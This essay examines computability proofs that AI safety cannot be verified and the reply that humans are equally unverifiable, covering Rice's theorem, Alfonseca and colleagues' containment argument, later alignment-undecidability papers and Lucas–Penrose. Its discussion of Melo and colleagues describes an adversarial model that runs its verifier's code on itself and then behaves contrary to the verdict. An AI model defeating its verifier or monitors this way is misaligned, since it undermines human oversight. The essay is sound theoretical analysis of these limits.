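# Humans as unverifiable agents: a reply to computability proofs against AI safety

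## The impossibility proofs and the reply that humans are unverifiable too

Computability theory, a branch of mathematical logic, studies which questions an algorithm can answer. Its founding results date from the 1930s, when Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed that no general method can answer certain precisely stated yes-or-no questions. In the 2020s, several authors applied these results to artificial intelligence (AI) and argued that no procedure can verify that an advanced AI system is safe. One reply is that humans are unverifiable by the same reasoning, and societies rely on them anyway.

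In this debate, a verifier is a procedure that takes a description of an agent and determines whether the agent has a stated property, such as never causing harm. It must always finish and always be correct, so a test that catches most dangerous systems does not count as a verifier.

### Turing machines and the halting problem

A Turing machine is an imaginary device with an endless tape, divided into squares, and a finite number of internal states. At each step it reads the symbol on one square. A fixed table then determines which symbol it writes there, whether it moves left or right, and which state comes next. When the machine reaches a halting state, it stops, and whatever is on the tape is its output.

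A Turing machine is a crude device, but the Church–Turing thesis assumes that it can compute any function that a person could compute by following fixed rules, or an "algorithm". Nobody can prove the thesis, because "following fixed rules" is an informal idea, but the rival definitions of computation, including modern programming languages, all turned out to be equivalent to Turing's. "Program" and "Turing machine" are therefore interchangeable below.

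The table of a Turing machine is finite, so one can write it as a string of symbols and put it on the tape of another machine. A universal machine is a Turing machine that can carry out the instructions of any other. Given a description of machine T followed by an input I, it produces whatever T would have produced on I. An ordinary computer is a universal machine except that its memory is finite.

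The halting problem is to determine, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. Turing proved that it is undecidable, meaning that no single algorithm always halts with the right answer in every case. Suppose there were a program H that takes any program P and any input x, always finishes, and correctly reports whether P halts on x. We could then use H to write another program, D, which takes the text of a program P and runs H to check whether P halts when given its own text as input. If H reports that P halts, D loops forever, and if H reports that P runs forever, D stops. When D is given its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what H reports it will do. This contradicts the assumption that H is always correct, so H cannot exist.

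Logicians call this a diagonal argument, after Georg Cantor's proof that every list of real numbers leaves some real number out. Both arguments take something that supposedly covers every case and use it to construct a case that it misses or gets wrong.

Most later undecidability results are proved from this one by reduction, a construction showing that a solution to one problem would yield a solution to another already known to be unsolvable. The best known is Rice's theorem, published by Henry Gordon Rice in 1953, which states that every non-trivial property of what programs compute is undecidable over the class of all programs. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and some lack it. "What programs compute" means the pairing of inputs with outputs, regardless of the program's text. The theorem therefore doesn't cover whether a machine has at most 100 states, which is a question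 about its text that anyone can settle by counting.

The proof of Rice's theorem starts with a property and a program q that has it. Suppose that a program that never outputs anything lacks the property (if it has the property, swap the roles). For any machine T and input I, we can write a new program that runs T on I and, if that finishes, behaves exactly like q. If T halts on I, the new program computes what q computes, so it has the property. If T never halts, the new program never outputs anything, so it lacks the property. A checker for the property could therefore decide whether any T halts on any I. Since the halting problem is undecidable, no such checker can exist.

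### The proof about harm

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) apply this method to AI safety. They start from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's notion of a superintelligence, a system smarter than the best human minds in practically every field, and suppose that engineers have built a perfect box for it. They then ask whether experts who could study the system inside the box for as long as they liked could establish that it is safe to let out.

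In Alfonseca and colleagues' model, the system is a machine with a program R. It receives an input D, the state of the world, and acts on the world according to the output. Containing it takes two functions. Harm(R, D) returns TRUE if running R on D would harm humans, and FALSE otherwise. Control(R, D) calls Harm and then blocks the run or permits it. Control can't work without Harm, so the proof focuses on Harm. They assume, in the engineers' favor, that somebody has defined harm in a precise programming language.

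1. Suppose that Harm exists, so that it finishes with the right answer for every program R and every input D.
2. Write a program called HaltHarm, whose input is a pair: a Turing machine T and an input I for it. HaltHarm has two lines. It runs T on I, and after that it executes HarmHumans(), a routine that harms people and takes a finite time.
3. Running T on I hurts nobody, because a Turing machine only shuffles symbols and has no contact with the outside world. HaltHarm therefore harms people if and only if it gets to its last line, and it gets there if and only if T halts on I.
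4. Give Harm the program HaltHarm with the pair (T, I). Harm returns TRUE if and only if T halts on I.
5. T and I were arbitrary, so Harm would solve the halting problem. Turing proved that nothing can. Harm does not exist.

None of these steps involves intelligence. HaltHarm is a two-line program, and harm enters only as the name of a routine. If that routine is replaced with one that prints a soup recipe, the same five steps prove that no algorithm can tell in general which programs will print one. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, accordingly traces the core of the argument back to Rice.

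Alfonseca and colleagues need a further premise, Assumption 2, to get from programs in general to a superintelligence. They assume that, because R and the state of the world are arbitrarily complex, R must be able to simulate a universal machine, and D must include every input that such a machine can run on. They also assume that the language of R contains the operation HarmHumans. In support, they quote Turing's 1948 remark that a disciplined man with paper and pencil is in effect a universal machine. They conclude that the containment problem is incomputable.

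Their practical conclusion is milder than the title. At best, they write, engineers will have to accept an "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate" when they judge whether a machine is harmful. They point out that people run billions of programs every day without any formal guarantee, and are confident for all practical purposes that their phones will not start a nuclear war. They consider it unclear whether that confidence can extend to a superintelligence. They reject restricting the class of programs until verification becomes possible, as engineers do for train scheduling, because they argue that a system meant to help with epidemics or poverty cannot work within such limits.

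### All programs, and one given program

The theorem quantifies over all programs and all inputs, so it rules out a single algorithm that gives the right answer for every pair (R, D). It does not rule out knowing the answer for a particular program. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge this for the halting problem in their list of definitions. The result shows that not every program is predictable, but it does not show that none are.

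For any yes-or-no question about one fixed program on one fixed input, a correct algorithm trivially exists, because either the program that prints "yes" or the program that prints "no" is correct. Finding out which one is correct can be hard, but for many programs it is easy.

HaltHarm is a single program, yet no algorithm can sort all its harmful inputs from its harmless ones. But a program that simulates any machine it is given, prints the result, and contains no call to HarmHumans is just as universal, and on the paper's own definitions the right answer for it is FALSE on every input. Assumption 2 is therefore too weak to support the corollary. The ability to simulate a universal machine puts a system in a class that no algorithm can sort, but whether anyone can verify that particular system depends on how its builders put it together.

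The public heard a stronger claim than the theorem supports. The Max Planck Society's press text about the paper, *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, includes the words "no single algorithm", but its headline drops the quantifier. Getting from the theorem to the headline requires an unproved step, the bridge premise, from "no algorithm decides safety for every system" to "no particular system can justifiably be trusted". Much of the dispute about humans is really about this premise.

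### Later papers

The most direct challenge to the 2021 paper concerns its use of Rice's theorem. Alfonseca and colleagues apply the theorem to any non-trivial property of a Turing machine and infer that people may be unable to tell even whether a superintelligence has arrived. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, objects that the theorem covers only traits determined entirely by a machine's inputs and outputs. Intelligence is probably not such a trait, since it seems to depend on speed as well. Few people would have been impressed by a ChatGPT that took a year to write each reply. Containment may not be such a trait either. Two machines can give identical outputs even if one of them writes a secret on its tape halfway through and then erases it, and someone watching the tape could read the secret. For traits that depend on how a machine works, Rice's theorem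 alone doesn't show whether they are decidable, and Fox regards the question as open.

The objection has limits, some of which Fox acknowledges. If "contained" refers to outputs alone, which is how Fox reads the 2021 paper, then containment is undecidable, and Fox suspects it may be undecidable on the richer definition too. The HaltHarm proof also survives, because it is a direct reduction that does not use Rice's theorem. It requires only that running T on I is itself harmless. Fox's objection mainly weakens the claim about recognising superintelligence.

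Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept the impossibility result. They illustrate it with an adversarial model that runs a copy of the verifier's code on itself and then behaves contrary to the verdict, an adaptation of Turing's program D. But they stress that the theorem concerns arbitrary models. Engineers can instead start from a finite stock of components and operations that they have proved aligned, and combine them in ways that preserve the property. This yields infinitely many systems that are aligned by construction. The essential condition is that the system always halts. A network with a fixed input of L bits and a fixed amount of computation has only 2^L possible inputs, so checking them all is possible in principle, though infeasible in practice. Putting a language model in a loop can remove the halting guarantee,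 because the resulting agent may never halt even if the model halts on every call. The published version, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), emphasises the positive result in its title, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*.

*No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) adds a difficulty unrelated to halting, which is that nobody can test infinitely many inputs. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 for every number between 0 and 1 that lies above some threshold, and counts as aligned if the threshold is at most 0.05. Classifiers with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 behave identically except on inputs between those two values, so a tester who never tries an input in that gap cannot tell the aligned one from the misaligned one. Agarwal combines this with results on computational difficulty into a trilemma: no procedure can be sound (it certifies no misaligned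 system), complete (it rejects no aligned one) and tractable (it runs in reasonable time) at once, though any two are achievable.

The testing half of that argument applies only to a verifier that feeds in inputs and watches outputs. Someone who could read the threshold from the classifier's parameters would settle the example immediately. Agarwal also remarks that deployed language models, with fixed context windows and finite numerical precision, are not Turing-complete (able to simulate every Turing machine) in the sense that Rice's theorem requires. For these models, the obstacle is the amount of computation that checking takes in the worst case.

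*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) makes the broadest claims. It argues that no verifier of a fixed system can be infallible, complete and tractable at once. Limiting the problem to finite hardware does not help, because a guarantee across all finite configurations is again undecidable. For a system that rewrites its own code, if the rewriting can turn at least one safe program into an unsafe one, then under some technical conditions no algorithm can tell in general whether safety will survive the next rewrite. The proof again uses Rice's theorem, applied to the property "keeps its safety status after rewriting". Appointing a second AI as supervisor only moves the problem to the supervisor, which must be just as general as the system to be able to audit it.

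Gumbau Mezquita presents this partly as a rebuttal of Melo and colleagues, but the two papers disagree less than that suggests. Gumbau Mezquita grants that one fixed, finite system can be checked in principle, though doing so might take prohibitive resources. Melo and colleagues never promised a guarantee for every configuration. They still disagree about whether a certificate for one system is worth much once the system can change itself. Gumbau Mezquita also concedes that none of this shows that self-modifying systems are actually unsafe.

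### The parity reply

The parity reply is that an impossibility proof about AI systems applies equally to humans. Nobody has a procedure that takes a description of a person and determines whether that person will ever cause harm, and if the proofs work for machines, they seem to work for people too. Yet people trust one another with scalpels, car keys and savings every day, often with good reason. If we can trust a surgeon without such a procedure, it is hard to see why the lack of one should rule out trusting an AI system.

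People who reply that humans are unverifiable too can mean two different things. They may be trying to refute the case against trusting AI. If unverifiable agents never deserve trust, then no human does, but some humans plainly do, so the case must contain a mistake. Or they may accept the proofs in full, for machines and people alike, and add that trust in people has always come from institutions, incentives and track records rather than proof. An AI system would then have to earn trust from the same sources.

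## The proof applied to a person

To support Assumption 2, Alfonseca and colleagues quote a remark by Turing about a human being. In a 1948 report for Britain's National Physical Laboratory, Turing argued that a person who has writing materials and an eraser, and is held strictly to his instructions, "is in effect a universal machine". If the ability to simulate any Turing machine makes a superintelligence unverifiable, it should make this person unverifiable too.

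In 1948 "computer" was still a job title for people who calculated by hand. Turing had arrived at his machines in 1936 by working out what such a person does at each step. She looks at a symbol, remembers where she is in the procedure, writes something down and moves on. Because he modelled the machines on these steps, a person can carry out the same procedures they do.

CSER quotes the same sentence and draws the opposite conclusion. It grants that a person could in principle execute any program, but argues that we would hardly call people "unpredictable in principle", because they have reasons for the procedures they carry out. Most people do have such reasons most of the time, but this doesn't affect the proof, which requires only that someone could give the clerk any rulebook.

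### The reduction with a clerk in the machine's place

A hypothetical clerk works in an archive and follows exactly whatever rulebook is on her desk. The verifier tries to determine whether she will ever burn the archive down.

1. Suppose that a verifier for people exists. It takes a description of a person, including the rulebook she follows and the papers in front of her. It always finishes, and it correctly reports whether she will ever burn the archive.
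2. Take any Turing machine T and any input I. Rewrite each row of T's table as an instruction in English, such as "if you are on page 4 and the square shows a 1, rub it out, write a 0, move one square to the left and turn to page 7". Copy I onto squared paper. On the page for the halting state, write "burn the archive".
3. Put the rulebook and the paper on the clerk's desk. Pencil marks set nothing on fire, so she burns the archive if and only if T halts on I.
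4. Ask the verifier about this clerk. Its answer is also the answer to the question whether T halts on I.
5. T and I were arbitrary, so the verifier would solve the halting problem. No such verifier exists.

This is the HaltHarm proof with a person carrying out the two lines. Step 2 must be mechanical for the construction to give us an algorithm for halting, and it is, since a short program could turn any machine table into a rulebook.

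The proof is about rulebooks and has little to do with the clerk. She is the same woman in every case, with the same character and habits, and only the papers on her desk change. The same is true of the machine version, where HaltHarm is one fixed program and only its input varies. Both proofs show that an agent who will carry out any instructions is as hard to predict as the instructions are, which is different from finding hidden malice in the agent.

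### A clerk who tests Goldbach's conjecture

In 1742 the mathematician Christian Goldbach conjectured that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. A clerk can look for a counterexample by hand, following a rulebook. She starts at 4 and takes the even numbers in order. For each one she subtracts the primes in turn, from 2 upwards, and checks whether what remains is also prime. With 28 she tries 2, which leaves 26, then 3, which leaves 25, then 5, which leaves 23. Since 23 is prime, she goes on to 30. If she runs out of primes to try for a number, that number is a counterexample, and the rulebook requires her to burn the archive.

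She will therefore burn the archive if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is false. The conjecture was still open in September, when the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *GPT-6 Astra取得哥德巴赫猜想重大突破* (2026) that an AI system had proved a weaker statement. In that version, the two numbers need not be prime as long as each has an odd number of prime factors. Computers have checked the original conjecture for all even numbers up to 4 × 10^18, according to De Econometrist (2026). The clerk would need about 63 billion years to get that far if she checked one even number a second without sleeping. An arithmetic mistake is therefore a greater risk to the archive than a real counterexample.

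With unlimited time the question is harder, but it still has an answer, since the archive is safe if the conjecture is true and will burn if it is false. Waiting long enough will reveal that the conjecture is false if it is, but showing that it is true requires a proof. The conjecture may also be true but unprovable from the usual axioms of mathematics, in which case nobody can show from those axioms that the archive is safe.

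Until recently, the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how the primes are distributed, would have made an equally good example. Mathematicians can restate it as the claim that a certain search through the whole numbers never finds anything, so a clerk could have run that search instead. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, presented a proof that he had produced with the company's model Claude. Hindustan Times, in *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, reports that two independent groups confirmed it the next day. We now know that a clerk running this search will never burn anything, but establishing this about one rulebook took 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for checking proofs.

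Goldbach's conjecture may be settled too, since the same article counts hundreds of old problems that mathematicians have solved with AI since September. A proof would settle the question for one more clerk, but it would bring nobody closer to a method that works for every clerk, and the reduction rules out only such a uniform method. CSER makes the parallel point about mathematics that no procedure can prove or refute every statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof.

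### What the reduction asks of the clerk

A person is universal only if she has endless paper and unlimited time, like Turing's universal machine, but real clerks die and archives run out of paper. Suppose a clerk carries out one step of the rulebook per second, eight hours a day, 250 days a year, for forty years, or 288 million steps in all. With that deadline, whether she will burn the archive before she retires is decidable, because we can run her rulebook for that many steps on an ordinary laptop in seconds.

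Even a short rulebook can take longer to follow than the clerk will live. Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate this with busy beavers, which are Turing machines that write as many symbols as a machine of their size can before halting. One machine with five states, found in 1989, has a table of only ten rows but runs for 47,176,870 steps, which would take the clerk about six and a half years. A machine with six states, found in 2010, has twelve rows and runs for more than 10^36534 steps, so she could never finish. An office that replaces each retiring clerk could get further than one person, but it would also be limited by its supply of paper.

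The deadline also helps with an AI system, but less. A laptop can check the clerk's whole career because she is slow. If a system already runs on the fastest hardware available, there is no much faster machine to simulate it on, so checking it by simulation takes about as long as running it.

The proof also makes a stranger demand, that the clerk obey every line of the rulebook, including the last. Real people get bored and miscopy digits, and most would refuse to burn the archive. Halting then no longer determines harm, because she may refuse although T has halted, or burn the archive after a copying error although T would have run forever. Strictly, the theorem is about an ideal clerk. The machine version makes the same idealisation, since real chips overheat and occasionally flip a bit. Dropping the idealisation removes the proof that no verifier exists, but it doesn't provide one, and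 a verifier would then also have to predict when she will stop obeying.

Some disobedience does make a person safe, however. A clerk who would never burn the archive, even if her rulebook required it, can still carry out any calculation up to the last page. She is therefore as universal as her colleague, yet the right answer to whether she will burn the archive is "no" for every rulebook. She is the human counterpart of the universal program with no call to HarmHumans. The theorem gives no reason to doubt that such people exist, but it is difficult to find out that somebody is one of them.

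Finally, a harmful act must be within her reach. If the archive is in a locked vault in another town, the answer is again "no" for every rulebook. An employer can easily put a single act out of her reach, but preventing all harm this way is close to impossible, because anyone with hands and a voice can hurt people in more ways than an employer could list. Alfonseca and colleagues doubt that builders could do much better by confining an AI. A system that only answers questions might still talk its guards into something harmful, and isolating it completely would sacrifice its benefits.

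### Finite memory

The most common reply to undecidability results is that real devices are finite. A device with n bits of memory can be in at most 2^n states. If it is deterministic and nothing outside affects it, each state determines the next. If it is still running after 2^n steps, it must have been in some state twice, so it will repeat itself forever. We can therefore decide whether it halts by counting its steps. A device with three bits, for example, has eight states, so if it is still running after eight steps, it will never stop.

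Outside influences complicate the check but don't make it infinite. One can draw each state as a point, add an arrow for every message that might arrive, and look for a path to a harmful state. Chance events inside the device only add arrows.

But a property that is decidable in principle may be impractical to check. A system with n = 300 bits of memory, too few to store forty letters of text, has about 2 × 10^90 possible states, far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe.

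The argument works for a brain as well as for a computer. A brain has limited volume and energy, so on the usual understanding of physics it can be in only finitely many distinguishable states. The papers on the clerk's desk add only a finite amount of memory. So anyone who defends humans against the proof by saying that brains are finite also defends every computer ever built. An opponent may answer that 10^90 states are as bad as infinitely many for any checker we could build. This is reasonable, but it is an objection about how much computation checking would take, and it applies to brains too.

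Finiteness also does not restore a single method for all sizes. Alfonseca and colleagues take this lesson from Tibor Radó's 1962 proof about busy beavers. The problem may be decidable for each number of states n, but the algorithm has to become more complex without limit as n grows. Gumbau Mezquita's point about a guarantee across all finite configurations also applies to people. If the clerk may always send for another sheet of paper, each office is finite, but no single algorithm covers them all.

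### If human thought is not computable

People are no easier to verify even if they are not machines. Many philosophers and some scientists deny that people are machines. The physicist Roger Penrose, for example, argues that human thought includes steps that no algorithm can reproduce.

The reduction requires only that a person can follow a rulebook if she chooses to, so it holds even if clerks have powers beyond computation. A verifier for all people would have to be right about those who follow their rulebooks exactly, and we could solve the halting problem by applying it to them alone. Adding more capable members to a class cannot make the whole class decidable if part of it was already undecidable, and it may give an algorithm more cases to get wrong.

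Non-computable thought might help a human inspector, because the verifier in these proofs is an algorithm and the theorem does not limit an inspector whose insight goes beyond algorithms. But she could apply that insight to programs as well as to people, so it would not make people easier to verify than AI systems. It might also be of little use with other people. In 1939 Turing described machines that can consult an "oracle", an imaginary device that determines whether any given ordinary machine halts. The same diagonal argument shows that no machine with this oracle can decide halting for all machines that have it. If the inspector and the people she inspects share a power of this kind, a similar limit applies to her.

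The reduction fails for people only if they can do less than Turing supposed and cannot follow written rules at all. People do follow written rules, for example when they do long division.

### The missing source text

The human case is worse in one respect. The proofs assume that the verifier has a complete and accurate description of the agent, and they show that even then no algorithm can always extract the answer. A program's text is such a description, but nobody has one for a person. The clerk's rulebook is legible, but whether she will follow it depends on the rest of her, and no scan or interview turns that into something a verifier could read.

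A verifier of people therefore has to infer what someone is like from what she does, as the tester does in Agarwal's example of the two classifiers. That tester could look up the threshold, but an employer has nothing similar to consult when choosing between two applicants who have behaved impeccably in every situation so far. CSER also mentions that engineers can write programs with transparency in mind, whereas nobody designed people to be predictable. It is debatable how much of this advantage present AI systems keep, since the text of a large neural network consists mostly of billions of numbers, which engineers can study but can't read like a rulebook.

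### Earlier results on predicting people

Long before the papers on AI, philosophers and economists had asked whether there are people nobody can predict, even in principle. Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, gave a proof that such people can exist. It has the same structure as Turing's proof, with a stubborn person in place of the program D.

A predictor tries to infer which of several options a chooser will take. Let ū_i be the value to the chooser of option i if the predictor has foreseen it, and let u be the extra value of an option he has not foreseen. The chooser is "contrapredictive" if u is greater than the difference between the largest and the smallest ū_i, so that she would rather take the worst option unforeseen than the best one foreseen. A poker player deciding whether to bluff comes close to this. Scriven also assumes that the chooser is rational,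 is physically able to take any of the options, knows what information the predictor has, and can work out its consequences before she must choose.

Suppose the predictor's information correctly implies that she will take option 3. She has the same information, so she works out the prediction and takes another option. This contradicts the assumption that the prediction was correct. So the information either contains an error or doesn't imply which option she will take. Keeping the prediction secret makes no difference, because she can work it out herself.

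Scriven uses an experiment on himself to answer the objection that he has simply assumed she is free to do the opposite of what a perfect predictor would foresee. Someone guesses aloud whether he will turn his head left or right, and he does the opposite. Each guess has one chance in two of matching what an all-knowing psychologist would have said. The chance that no guess has matched is one in four after two rounds, one in eight after three, and so on. Since he defies every guess, after many rounds he has almost certainly defied a perfect one at least once.

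Scriven says that the theorem leaves a great deal predictable. It does not apply to people who have no wish to surprise anyone, and he gives the compulsive and the rationally benevolent as examples. It also fails if the predictor knows something and the chooser is unaware that he knows it. Vague predictions are still possible. The predictor can be sure that the chooser will take some option and, if there are many, fairly sure that she will not take a particular one. Once she has chosen, a complete explanation of the choice may be possible. Scriven accepts determinism (quantum effects aside) but denies that it implies predictability. He also applies the theorem to computers, remarking that the contrary motive is "a simple matter to program". He had thus already drawn the parity between people and machines in 1965, although he started from the human case.

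The vague predictions matter most for safety. Verifying that someone will never cause harm requires predicting only that she will do nothing on the list of harmful things, not what she will do instead. A poker player may bluff unpredictably and still be perfectly safe to sit next to. Scriven's result threatens verification only if the chooser's wish to surprise extends to the harmful act itself, so that she would do harm because the verdict was that she wouldn't. The adversarial model of Melo and colleagues works this way, since it runs the verifier on itself and then does the reverse, but the motive is rare among people.

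In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), the philosophers David Lewis and Jane Shelby Richardson found a gap in how the proof handles time. They accept that the chooser, whom they call the avoider, can defeat a prediction if she manages to duplicate it. They also defend Scriven against the reply that the predictor should simply reverse his prediction. However many times he reverses it, he has to end with some prediction, and she duplicates that one.

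Scriven's argument shows something only if the predictor has enough capacity to finish his calculation. If he runs out of time, his failure shows only that he lacked the capacity. The avoider must also finish her calculation, or she never finds out what to avoid. But each calculation has to take account of the other. Suppose each of them needs slightly more steps than the other performs. If the predictor can do 1,000 steps, the avoider needs more than 1,000, and then the predictor needs more than that, so no pair of numbers satisfies both. Lewis and Richardson compare this to two countries that each want to be better armed than the other. Scriven assumes that some pair of capacities is enough for both sides at once. Lewis and Richardson call this the Compatibility Premise and see no reason to believe it. They think his argument is better read as a proof that the premise is false.

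One could try to save Scriven's argument by letting the avoider calculate for as long as she likes before she chooses. Lewis and Richardson reply that they will grant her any time limit, however high, but not unlimited time. If she could have unlimited time, so could the predictor, and then neither would ever finish unless the Compatibility Premise is true after all.

They concede that for any given predictor there is a possible avoider whom he cannot predict, but they deny that there is a single avoider whom no possible predictor could predict. The two claims differ only in the order of "any" and "some", and the undecidability theorem differs from its headline in the same way. For every candidate verifier, there is some clerk with some rulebook whom it gets wrong. It does not follow that every verifier gets the same clerk wrong, and in fact there is no clerk with a fixed rulebook, and no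 program, that every verifier gets wrong.

*On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (Foster and Young, 2001), a later game theory paper, considers perfectly rational players who don't know what their opponents want, a problem that extra computing time would not solve. In its example, A and B each lay down a penny every day. If the pennies match, B buys A a treat, and if they differ, A buys B one. The treat is an ice cream cone, a milk shake, a coke or a bag of chips, depending on how the coins fall, and neither player knows how much the other likes any of them.

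Suppose A expects B to play tails. A wants to match, so A is certain to play tails. If B, who wants to mismatch, predicts A well, B expects this and plays heads, so A's prediction was wrong. No pair of confident predictions can both be right. Both players can predict well only if at least one chooses at random and the other predicts the odds. But a rational player randomises only if both options are worth exactly the same to her. If B gives A a 12.7% chance of playing heads, for instance, B will randomise only if one weighted sum of her feelings about buying cones and eating chips exactly equals another about drinking coke and buying shakes. Foster and Young assume that nature draws the players' tastes from a continuous range before the game begins, so the probability of such a coincidence is zero. So on any given day, at least one player is predicting badly.

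This simple version, which builds on work by the economist James Jordan, assumes that the players think only about today. Foster and Young extend it to players who plan ahead, with any initial beliefs and any method of learning from what they have seen. They count a player as having learned to predict if her average squared error shrinks to zero over time, so she can still blunder occasionally. In the games their theorem covers, at least one player never learns to predict. The published abstract of *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* states that the predictions are substantially wrong a positive fraction of the time, which is more cautious than the manuscript's "almost every time period."

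The result depends on rivals who react to each other and whose preferences stay hidden. If the prize is always one dollar and both players know it, the difficulty disappears, because each can work out that the other should play heads half the time. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer had earlier shown that players learn to predict each other if their initial beliefs give some probability to the strategies their opponents actually use, although John Nachbar argued that this condition is hard to meet in games of this kind. The players' failure also need not extend to onlookers. If each player assumes that the opponent will keep playing heads as often as before, and responds as well as possible, then in games like matching pennies the long-run frequency of heads settles at its equilibrium value. An onlooker who keeps count could forecast that frequency quite well even while A and B kept misjudging each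 other.

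## The Lucas–Penrose argument and the objection that it applies to humans

In 1961 the Oxford philosopher John Lucas argued that no machine can do everything a human mind can do, because of a limit on formal reasoning that Kurt Gödel had discovered thirty years earlier. Roger Penrose defended versions of the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). Many of their critics replied that people are subject to the same limit, or at least that nobody has shown otherwise.

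### Gödel's two incompleteness theorems

A formal system consists of axioms and rules of inference precise enough that an algorithm can check whether a given text is a proof. The system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. It is sound if everything it proves is true. Soundness is the stronger condition, since a system can prove false statements without contradicting itself.

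The first incompleteness theorem, in the form Barkley Rosser gave it in 1936, states that for any consistent formal system that can handle the addition and multiplication of whole numbers, there is a statement about whole numbers that the system can neither prove nor disprove.

Gödel numbered the formulas and proofs of such a system F, which turned statements about proofs into statements about numbers. He then constructed a sentence, G(F), that amounts to "F does not prove this sentence". Suppose F does prove it. Checking a proof is only a calculation, so F can also prove that the proof exists. This contradicts G(F), which F has also proved, so F is inconsistent. If F is consistent, therefore, it does not prove G(F), which means that G(F) is true.

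The second theorem states that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. The reasoning in the last paragraph is elementary enough for F to carry out, so F proves the conditional "if F is consistent, then G(F) is true". If F could also prove its own consistency, it would prove G(F), which it can't do.

The Gödel sentence is equivalent to the claim that a search for a contradiction among the theorems of F never ends. Penrose calls any claim that a particular computation never halts a P-sentence. Goldbach's conjecture is also a P-sentence, since it is true if and only if the clerk's search for a counterexample never ends.

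### Lucas's argument

The idea that people can outdo any logic machine predates Lucas. The logician Emil Post wrote in 1941 that once someone builds such a machine, "we could prove a theorem it does not prove". On reflection, Post concluded only that people cannot construct a machine that does all the thinking they can. Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, made the much stronger claim that minds cannot be explained as machines. His argument has five steps.

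1. A machine has a finite number of types of operation and a finite number of built-in assumptions. We can write the assumptions down as axioms and the operations as rules of inference, so every machine corresponds to a formal system.
2. A machine that models the mind must be able to state truths of arithmetic, because minds can. The statements it can produce as true are the theorems of its system, F.
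3. If F is inconsistent, it proves everything, and the machine is no model of a mind. If F is consistent, it cannot prove its Gödel sentence G(F), so the machine cannot produce G(F) as true.
4. We can follow Gödel's reasoning from outside the system and see that G(F) is true.
5. A mind can therefore do something that this machine cannot. The machine was arbitrary, so no machine is an adequate model of the mind.

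Lucas calls G(F) "the Achilles' heel of the cybernetical machine". Adding G(F) to the machine's axioms produces a new machine with its own Gödel sentence, which a mind can again see to be true. The same problem arises if the machine has a routine that keeps adding Gödel sentences forever. The routine follows a finite rule, so the enlarged machine still corresponds to a formal system, and the theorem applies to it.

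Lucas compares the argument to a game in which the mechanist, who believes that the mind is a machine, goes first. The mechanist specifies any machine he likes, and Lucas looks for something that a mind can do but the machine can't. The mechanist may then improve the machine, but Lucas gets another turn each time.

Lucas later acknowledged that Turing's halting theorem would have been easier to use, because it is simpler to prove and applies to machines directly. In *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, Lucas (2003) explains that he preferred Gödel's theorem because it gave him "something more". Gödel's theorem supplies a sentence that is true as well as unprovable, and the whole argument depends on the claim that people can see that it is true.

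### Turing's and Putnam's objections

Turing answered an argument of this kind in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), eleven years before Lucas published his. He accepts that every particular machine has limits but replies that nobody has proved that the human intellect is free of them. He adds that people often give wrong answers themselves, and that finding a question one machine cannot answer is only a "petty triumph", because another machine may be able to answer it.

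Lucas replies to the remark about petty triumphs that he is trying to show only that minds are different from machines, not that they are better. The mechanist claims that some single machine can do whatever a mind can do, so one shortfall in each machine is enough to refute him, even if it is trivial and many other machines lack it. This answers the remark but not Turing's main point, since step 4 still asserts without proof that people can do what the machine cannot.

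The philosopher Hilary Putnam explained in 1960 why step 4 is doubtful. A person who applies Gödel's reasoning to a machine whose system is F can establish only that *if* F is consistent, then G(F) is true. F proves the same conditional, so she has not yet proved anything the machine can't. To assert G(F) itself, she has to know that F is consistent. Most mathematicians are confident that the axioms of arithmetic are consistent, but a system that reproduced a whole human mind would be far more complicated.

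Looking at a system from outside often does little to show whether its Gödel sentence is true. *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel’s Theorem* (Krajewski, 2020) gives the example of NF, a set theory that W. V. Quine devised in 1937 and whose consistency was then still in doubt. Anyone could write down NF's Gödel sentence, but nobody could see whether it was true. Randall Holmes and Sky Wilshaw settled the question in 2024 with a long proof that they checked in Lean.

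Lucas already recognized in 1961 that his argument needed consistency, and he argues that a person may properly assert her own. Gödel's second theorem rules out a formal proof of a system's consistency within that system, but it allows informal reasons for believing in it, and Lucas thinks we have good ones. He says that we do not assert just anything, that we withdraw one of two contradictory statements when we notice them, and that we could not think at all without assuming that we are basically consistent. These are fair reasons for confidence, but they fall short of seeing that G(F) is true, and it is hard to see why a machine that corrected its mistakes could not have similar reasons.

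Lucas's later reply relies on the game. The mechanist offers a machine as a model of the mind, so he must vouch for its consistency, and Lucas can accept this assurance. If there is any doubt, Lucas asks the mechanist whether the machine would prove its own Gödel sentence. If it would, it is inconsistent and therefore not a model of the mind. If it would not, it is consistent, since an inconsistent system proves everything, and so its Gödel sentence is true.

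Krajewski objects that the mechanist may not know the answer when Lucas asks whether a machine is consistent. An inconsistent machine will eventually prove a contradiction, but nothing a consistent machine does proves that it is consistent. No algorithm can decide which machines are consistent, or even list all and only the consistent ones. Lucas therefore relies on the mechanist to verify consistency. A mechanist who could do this for every machine would have a power that no algorithm has, which is what Lucas set out to prove. Lucas's question is also easy to mechanise, so a machine could put it to Lucas.

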